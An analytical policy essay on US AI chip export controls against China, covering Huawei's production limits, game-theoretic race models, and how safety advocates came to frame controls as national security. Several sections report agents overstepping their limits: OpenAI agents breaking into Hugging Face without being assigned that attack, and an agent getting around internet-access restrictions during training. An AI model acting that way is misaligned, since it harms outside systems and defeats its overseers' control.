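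DeepSeek's experience suggests that the software is improving too. The company couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, and used some of them in training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cautions that Huawei never specified which stage of training used its chips, and the first stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, is by far the most expensive. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei chips in 2027.

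Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei is growing more slowly than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, will fall from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that favour Huawei. Epoch AI also estimates just under 4% for 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2% as much computing power as the United States.

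High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, of which only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China and half will use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

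Both sides are partly right because they are mostly talking about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips to China sends customers to Huawei, while bans on selling memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can make for them.

It is less clear that selling China more chips now would weaken Huawei. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that H200 sales help Chinese companies train models in the short term but don't appear to change China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 also suggest this, since Chinese officials were protecting domestic chipmakers from a chip that Washington was willing to sell. Critics of the controls could answer that Beijing became this determined only after years of American controls, and that it is now too late to undo the effect.

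### China without the controls

Estimating how far the controls have slowed Chinese AI requires comparing its progress with what would have happened without them. Researchers can see how many chips Chinese companies have, but they have to guess how many the companies would otherwise have bought, how they would have used them and how hard they would have tried to save computing power.

Chinese AI companies would have been limited by money even without the controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five biggest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing in both countries, the American companies would still get about seven and a half times as much. But Chinese companies may be spending less partly because they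 can't buy the chips they want, so the controls probably account for some of that gap.

The rejected H200 applications are better evidence that the controls matter, because they show what two companies tried to buy. Those chips would have added about as much computing as China's entire rented pool. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s exported from the United States to China in 2026 would provide more computing than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

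ChinaTalk has modeled how much the November 2026 rule would delay China's supply of computing for advanced models. For every 10% of China's rented computing that the rule stops, ChinaTalk estimates a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028. The models themselves would probably be delayed less, for the same reasons that the model gap is smaller than the compute gap.

The early record is hard to interpret because Chinese companies bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s before BIS restricted those chips in October 2023, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. The success of DeepSeek's models in early 2025 therefore reflects gaps in the first version of the controls more than the effect of the later ones. The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient and to publish their models. If so, China would have had more chips without the controls, but perhaps less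 skill at using them.

The next two years should provide a better test, because Huawei is running out of foreign memory just as BIS begins to restrict rented chips. If BIS enforces the new rule and Chinese models fall a year or more behind, the controls will look much more effective than they do now. If the gap stays around six months, distillation and efficiency are probably making up for most of the missing chips. We would learn much less from a small gap if BIS granted most licences or ignored violations, since Chinese developers could still use the chips.

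## Do chip controls make an AI race more or less dangerous?

Chip controls make an AI race less dangerous if the leading country spends the extra time on safety. They can make it more dangerous if the leader wastes that time, or if the controls leave the trailing country desperate but still capable. Two formal models show how the danger changes with the size of the lead, the hostility between the rivals and what they know about each other. Some real-world evidence also comes from 2026, when American AI companies spent a few weeks of their country's lead on safety and President Trump gave the lead as his reason not to slow down.

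### Teams that can skimp on safety

In a race, a developer can go faster by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a small mathematical model. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
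- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

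Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. When every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team:

safety level = lead ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

If the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.5. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.25, and its AI would then succeed less than a quarter of the time. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds half the time, and the second team values that success half as much as its own, so staying behind is worth an average of 0.25. Overtaking would gain it nothing, so the leader can keep its safety level at 0.5 without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1, the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.2,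 and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

This supports chip controls, since a longer lead lets the leader be safer. But in the formula, enmity lowers safety. If controls doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

With μ set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
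|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take large risks, and a team that knows a rival is close will drop precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

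The race is also safer when μ is high, meaning that having a lot of chips counts for much more than cutting corners. Cutting corners then barely improves a team's position, so teams are careful. When μ is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

This model's main weakness for judging chip controls is that its leader always uses its whole lead for safety. The leader in the model knows the exact odds of disaster and weighs them correctly. A real leader might greatly underestimate the odds, or use its lead to get further ahead.

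### The laggard who gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to use a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge of the technology starts at level 1 or 2 and can rise to level 3. In every period, each state has the same chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

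A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Without a disaster, the winner of the race gets 0 and the loser gets −e. Since e is less than 1, each state would rather lose the race than share in a disaster.

A simplified example shows when the trailing state will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it uses its crude technology now, there is an 11% chance of disaster, a 39% chance of victory, and a 50% chance that nothing happens and it goes on to lose.

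- With enmity at 0.6, waiting costs 0.6. Gambling costs 0.11 for the possible disaster plus half of 0.6 for the possible failure, which makes 0.41. The state gambles.
- With enmity at 0.2, waiting costs 0.2. Gambling costs 0.11 plus 0.1, or 0.21. The state waits.

A longer lead doesn't always make the race safer. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has caught up can use a version of the technology it understands better. A state in between, whose technology might work, has the most reason to cut corners on safety, and the leader may then hurry to finish before its rival causes a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a gap is safer than a tie unless the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is very capable, in which case the tie is safer.

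In the model, a leader that uses its extra months to make the technology slightly safer could also make a disaster more likely overall. In one low-enmity example, both states can settle on holding back if a state's most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. Once that chance falls below about 17%, both use their most powerful version at every stage, so reducing it from 21% to 16% could increase the overall risk. Large safety improvements still reduce the overall risk, and even small ones tend to when enmity is high, because hostile states would use the technology anyway.

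Stafford and colleagues' model leaves out chips and assumes both states learn at the same speed, whereas chip controls are meant to slow one of them down. It also doesn't measure time in months, so it can't be used to judge whether China's lag of about six and a half months is a small gap or falls in the dangerous middle range. Chinese AI models are good enough for an army or a company to use, so China looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify widening or narrowing a gap, and think reducing enmity may work better.

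In one situation, a lead might help prevent the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two is of a certain size.

### How controls could make the race safer

The best safety argument for chip controls, and one that Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on, is that a larger lead gives a developer time to deal with problems in its models. A developer that finds something alarming in its newest model may need months to understand and fix it. It can stop to do that if its closest rival is a year behind, but it might carry on if the rival is only a month behind.

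In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment, meaning research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He also backs restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that Beijing can't take the lead during the slowdown (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

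Chhabra (2025), by then at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in having fewer competitors, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than expected, because much of Chinese developers' progress comes from following American ones closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American companies tested their models for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

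Using less compute would reduce the lead by more, but would not eliminate it. Effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, so by the formula that converts a compute advantage into months, a country that gave up half its training compute would lose about three months of its lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China and thinks this matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI gets better, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. The United States could therefore slow its research and still have far more AI at work than China. Parrack lists the failure of export controls as one of the main objections to his conclusion, since the advantage would shrink if China got the chips. On this view, someone who wants the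 United States to slow down also has a reason to want strict chip controls.

Controls could also keep the number of developers small, which lowers the risk in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. This part of the argument is weaker in practice, because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance all build strong models despite the controls. At least five American companies are also in the race, and controls on exports to China don't remove any of them.

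### How controls could make it more dangerous

Chip controls could also make a race more dangerous. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States wants a permanent advantage, they have a reason to hurry and to treat delays for safety as optional. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if the United States won the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

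The formal models represent hostility between competitors as an enmity term, e. Raising e either increases the chance of a disaster or leaves it unchanged, whatever the size of the lead.

Controls also encourage secrecy. A company that trains a model on smuggled chips has to hide where the chips are, so outsiders can't easily check whether the training is safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know less about each other take fewer risks, but that result is about hiding how capable a team is. Hiding an accident or a failed safety test keeps other developers from learning from it. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need for an agreement.

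A developer short of chips may also cut its safety work first, because safety tests use computing power without improving a model's scores. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, and a company with plenty of chips and a close rival faces the same temptation to put training first.

The leader in an AI race can also become complacent. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump said winning the competition with China would help deal with the risks. Anyone who believes that has little reason to use a lead for anything other than winning.

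Of these worries, complacency has the most support from the events of 2026, and Chinese urgency has less. China had set out to replace foreign technology before the United States restricted any AI chips, so the controls may only have added to existing urgency. Some of the year's most alarming accidents happened in the leading country. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though nobody had assigned them that attack. OpenAI wasn't short of chips, and its closest competitors were American.

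### A worked example

The effect of a lead depends on how much of it the leader spends. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the leading developer has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does no safety work, and that each month of its lead spent on safety lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points:

risk = 40 − 2.5 × months of lead × share of the lead spent

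| Lead | Share spent on safety | Months spent | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | One-half | 2 | 35% |
| 10 months | One-half | 5 | 27.5% |
| 10 months | One-tenth | 1 | 37.5% |
| 10 months | One-fifth | 2 | 35% |

Suppose the leader would have a 4-month lead without chip controls and a 10-month lead with them. If it uses half its lead for safety work in both cases, the controls lower the risk by 7.5 points. If the longer lead makes it complacent and it uses only a tenth, the controls raise the risk by 2.5 points. The controls leave the risk unchanged if it uses a fifth of the longer lead, because that gives two months of safety work, the same as without controls.

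The break-even share rises if the controls do other harm. If hostility and secrecy raised the starting risk from 40% to 45%, the leader would need four months of safety work, two-fifths of its lead, to get back to 35%. The share also rises if the controls add less time to the lead. The evidence on Chinese AI suggests a delay of months at most. If controls lengthened the lead only from 4 months to 6.5, the break-even share would be about 31%.

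This calculation is too simple in at least two ways. It assumes that risk falls in a straight line as safety work increases, so 16 months of work would remove the risk completely, which is hard to believe. It also counts only the risk from the leader's AI. If the leader spends five months of a ten-month lead on safety work, the rival is then only five months behind and may build an equally powerful system with no safety work. The leader's caution protects everyone only if the leader can use the remaining time to defend against the rival's system, share what it has learned or persuade the rival to be careful too.

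### Who has to be willing to slow down

A lead is useful only to someone who can decide to use the extra time it provides. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, orders his Plans A, B, C and D by how much will there is to reduce the risk, from a strong international agreement down to a leading company that takes few precautions. What a lead makes possible varies greatly across these plans.

If the United States and China agree to slow down together, the agreement provides the time for safety work, and an American lead matters much less. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes such an agreement, which he calls Plan A. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as a verified deal that would forbid rapid bursts of progress driven by AI doing AI research. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Both countries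 would also publish what happens in their main training data centres, including how they train their models. This would deliberately give away part of an American lead in return for faster progress on safety. A lead could still help the United States get a deal, or make a deal seem unnecessary.

An American lead over China in AI matters most when the American government is willing to slow its own companies but has no agreement with China. The length of the lead then roughly limits how long the companies can slow down, and any months that chip controls add could go directly into safety work.

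If a company is willing to slow down but its government isn't, the company has to worry about its closest American competitor, which may be only weeks behind. Chip controls on China do nothing to lengthen the company's lead over that competitor. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI would pass it long before any Chinese developer did, and the United States would keep almost all of its lead over China.

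If neither the government nor the leading company will slow down, a longer lead does little for safety. A few researchers inside the company may find ways to reduce the risk with few resources, but they would do so with or without the controls. In the worked example, the share of the lead spent on safety is close to zero, and the risk stays near 40% however long the lead is.

### Was the lead spent in 2026?

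American companies stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

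On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident it had better safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October because of problems in internal tests.

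These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But two weeks is only about 7% of a six-and-a-half-month lead, and in the worked example, a developer that used the same share of a 10-month lead would still face a risk of about 38%. The September pause might have used a larger share, depending on how long it lasted. The companies also paused mostly to fix particular failures, whereas Amodei had asked for a general slowdown to give alignment research time to catch up.

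Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed support, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

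Evaluators make a slowdown easier to trust because each company could learn whether the others were keeping to it, but they don't slow anything down by themselves. The second step would use up the lead, and Amodei said some kinds of coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for that support in July, when they called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP.

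On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay came out, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On 26 September, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive and thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident.

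Trump's refusal does not prove that a lead is useless for safety. A different president could use the same lead differently, and Amodei kept pressing for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. If ChinaTalk and Parrack are right, the United States also had room to slow down. Trump objected that any slowdown would put the lead at risk, and a president who thinks that way would have made the same objection with a lead of ten or twenty months.

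## Why did AI safety advocates argue in national-security terms?

AI safety advocates had three reasons to argue for chip controls in national-security terms. Many believed that an authoritarian government with very powerful AI would be a catastrophe in itself. Some judged that officials in Washington would act on warnings about China but not on warnings about AI escaping human control. Some worked for companies, or ran investment funds, that would profit if the United States raced to stay ahead. One person could have all three, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The strategy helped produce the chip controls and gave advocates access to senior officials. But companies that opposed regulation also cited the Chinese threat to fight the safety laws that many advocates wanted.

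### An alliance of democracies

The best-known plan for keeping powerful AI out of authoritarian hands comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei published in October 2024. Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article, Amodei also described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND:

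1. A group of allied democracies builds more powerful AI as quickly as it can.
2. The group keeps key chips away from its rivals.
3. It offers authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they become liberal democracies.
4. Countries that refuse face a stronger military equipped with AI.

The offer and the threat both depend on denying chips, because a rival with equally good AI could ignore them.

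Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar case that June in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on chips and electricity to beat China, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He also argued that a "healthy lead" would improve safety, because the United States could use some of it for extra work on alignment, for example, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

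Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely, which makes his argument about geopolitics also one about catastrophic risk. Dictatorships have often ended because people rebelled or the army changed sides. If AI made both impossible, nobody could remove the regime later, and people who care mainly about the long-term future would consider that almost as bad as extinction.

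The model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity (e) lowers the value of a rival's success from 1 to 1 − e, shows how much risk this belief can justify. Suppose a government will certainly lose if it is careful and certainly win if it is reckless, but recklessness brings a chance p of disaster. It should gamble whenever:

1 − p > 1 − e, which means p < e

A government that puts e at 0.3 should therefore accept any risk of disaster below 30%, and one that puts it at 0.9 should accept any risk below 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that officials would reason this way and tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". An advocate who persuades officials that a Chinese victory would be terrible may therefore win their support for chip controls, but also gives them a reason to take more risks at home.

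Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, criticise Aschenbrenner's plan on other grounds. They argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States, and that China might start a war before the United States finished building it. They also argue that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would want a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Events have supported this last objection most clearly, since Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down.

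Some of the sharpest criticism came from other people worried about AI risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it goes against American security interests. He reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He has also described a growing split among safety advocates, in which one camp argues that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side had better build it first.

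### What Washington would listen to

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Open Philanthropy had made a related bet when it funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The safety and security arguments had some shared origins. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint to people working on AI alignment, and says that Washington was already enthusiastic about "choke point technologies". Transformer reports that three more ideas spread among policymakers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022: that AGI would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would keep a decisive advantage. If all three are true, the United States has to stop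 China from reaching AGI first, and officials can try to do that with export controls. Addressing the danger that an American company might lose control of its own system required rules on American companies, which had powerful allies.

There is little direct evidence that advocates used the China argument purely as a tactic, since people rarely say they chose an argument for its audience. Buchanan came closest to saying so when he contrasted his colleagues' private reasons for the 2022 controls with their public ones, but he stood by the public ones. An advocate who used the argument only as a tactic would presumably drop it once he could make the safety case openly. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress on safety grounds and still backed chip controls, which suggests that he believes both arguments.

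Researchers had warned about this kind of argument before the United States restricted AI chips. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the risks of both race rhetoric and a real race, and concludes that either would make precautions less likely and cooperation between research groups harder.

### Who profits from a race

Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay came out. Transformer reports that the fund is worth over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which he had urged the country to build. He now earns money if the government takes his advice, though he may well have believed what he wrote, since people invest according to their beliefs.

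Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which sell rival models or give them away. Its paper on AI leadership in 2028 supports export controls and limits on distillation, in the hope that democracies can secure "a commanding lead" and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese competitors. If that is right, the controls were bringing the company little extra business at the time, though they might protect it later. TBPN Digest also reports that he put the American lead at "many years", which is hard to reconcile with estimates of about half a year.

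Commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's position, because the company has also accepted limits on itself by committing to outside evaluators and asking for legislation. Commercial interest explains OpenAI's position better. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI used the same argument against copyright rules.

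The technology industry was divided over chip controls. Chip sellers have an interest in opposing them. Nvidia called the controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger ones.

### The campaigns against selling the H20 and H200

When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, safety advocates were on the same side as traditional China hawks. In a letter to Howard Lutnick quoted by Phenomenal World, security experts and former Trump officials complained that the decision endangered America's "economic and military edge" in AI. The hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies joined the argument that September with *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). The paper says that Xi Jinping's drive for technological self-reliance came before the American controls, and that the United States should deny China advanced AI technology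 because China wants it for its armed forces.

A similar group objected to the H200 decision in December. Jake Sullivan, a Democrat, attacked it, and Amodei compared selling such chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk post, the user alesziegler wrote that the arguments against the sales didn't make sense to them, although people whose judgement they respected thought the sales were very bad for humanity.

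Nvidia and its allies in the White House answered in the same terms. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", so it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Once both sides agreed that the aim was to beat China, they were arguing about how to do it, and Nvidia had a respectable answer. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that both camps are wrong, because the hawks ignore the harm to American industry and the doves have too much faith in exporting everything. A safety advocate could have asked what Chinese developers would train on the chips and who would check, but those questions had little place in a dispute about how to win.

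The campaigns did not stop either decision. They may have helped in Congress, where the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and smuggling is only one reason.

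### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the story of a US–China race to decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story is in the West. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

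He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted AGI was close, that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project. Beijing wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Transformer adds that AI+, China's main plan for AI, never mentions AGI, and that the government has not tried to gather the country's compute in one place. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

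This is strong evidence against the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. It doesn't show what Chinese companies want, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. A government can also change its mind quickly or keep a project secret. The military argument for controls doesn't depend on a race to AGI.

If China isn't racing, American companies could slow down at less risk than Amodei fears. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. They add that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it keeps loosening its chip controls.

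Transformer's article covers the companies' side. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset" for American AI firms.

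The article discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. The same foundation funded CSET and work at RAND, supported fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and gave OpenAI $30 million. Its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. These ties could bias the article in the network's favour. The article names the network and describes its influence on Biden's chip policy, but its most damaging examples are about Meta, Palantir, Scale AI, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most of those examples are public statements and contracts, which readers can check.

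### Are export controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian's essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* discusses American researchers who take the security argument to China. According to Silicon Ranch's account, some of these researchers have told Chinese people about their work on export controls or assumed that they would support it. Qian asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with that. She cites the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. She therefore thinks that calling export controls "safety" damages cooperation.

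Silicon Ranch replies by reconstructing the Americans' reasoning:

1. Everyone wants to lower the risk of human extinction.
2. The spread of powerful AI raises that risk.
3. Export controls slow the spread.
4. So everyone should support export controls.

The last step is mistaken because it ignores who gets to keep the chips. But a policy that makes the world safer can still leave someone worse off, so Silicon Ranch counts export controls as safety measures. It says the label "safety" causes confusion, partly because supporters of export controls include people who worry about extinction, people who see China as an enemy, and people protecting American business.

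Silicon Ranch also argues that controls are compatible with cooperation. RAND can work on controls while other organisations, such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, talk to Chinese developers. Some joint work on safety frameworks has succeeded while the controls were in force, and Chinese developers have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. Silicon Ranch draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where the best policy is to stop their spread and cooperate on the safety of nuclear power, the next best is only to stop their spread, and the worst is to cooperate on safety without stopping their spread.

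Qian is right about the word "safety." When one country withholds chips from another, using that word hides a choice about who will have power, and the people on the losing side notice. The controls may still reduce risk. Silicon Ranch shows that a policy can do so even if it is unwelcome in China, but it assumes that these controls do, although China still has several strong developers.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because China did not agree to the chip controls and got nothing in return for them. States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to do so in exchange for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

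Silicon Ranch concedes that it isn't clear why safety requires limits on Chinese frontier models, because current models seem far from dangerous. If so, the controls have a security rationale but hardly any safety rationale for now. The concession became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because Chinese models are only about half a year behind. But those agents were American, so the incident is also a reason to restrict American developers.

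### What the advocates gained and what it cost them

National-security arguments brought real gains. It is hard to imagine a warning about superintelligence persuading Congress or BIS to adopt anything as strong as the October 2022 controls at that date. Much of the money, however, went to defence contractors and AI developers.

National-security arguments had a drawback for safety advocates, because companies cited the race with China to oppose safety laws in the United States. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements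 about the race and opposed "a patchwork" of state laws. Lawfare reports that supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws made the same argument in advertisements that said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released R1. The order had required companies to report large training runs, which was about as close as the United States had come to the compute controls that safety advocates wanted. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

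Zuckerberg was arguing that regulation would let China take the lead years before most safety advocates took an interest in chips, and companies would surely have used the argument against SB 1047 without the advocates' help. But advocates made it harder to answer by saying that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic, because they then had to explain why a testing law wouldn't cause one. There is a good answer, which is that a few weeks of testing use up little of the US lead, but it takes longer to explain than the argument it responds to.

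The harm in China is harder to measure. After Amodei wrote in favour of export controls, a Chinese AI engineer argued in a widely shared rebuttal that it was too late to contain the technology, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. Xiao (2026) observes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Washington increasingly treats competition with China as a security matter and less as one of innovation. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, one of the places where Americans would look for partners in safety work.

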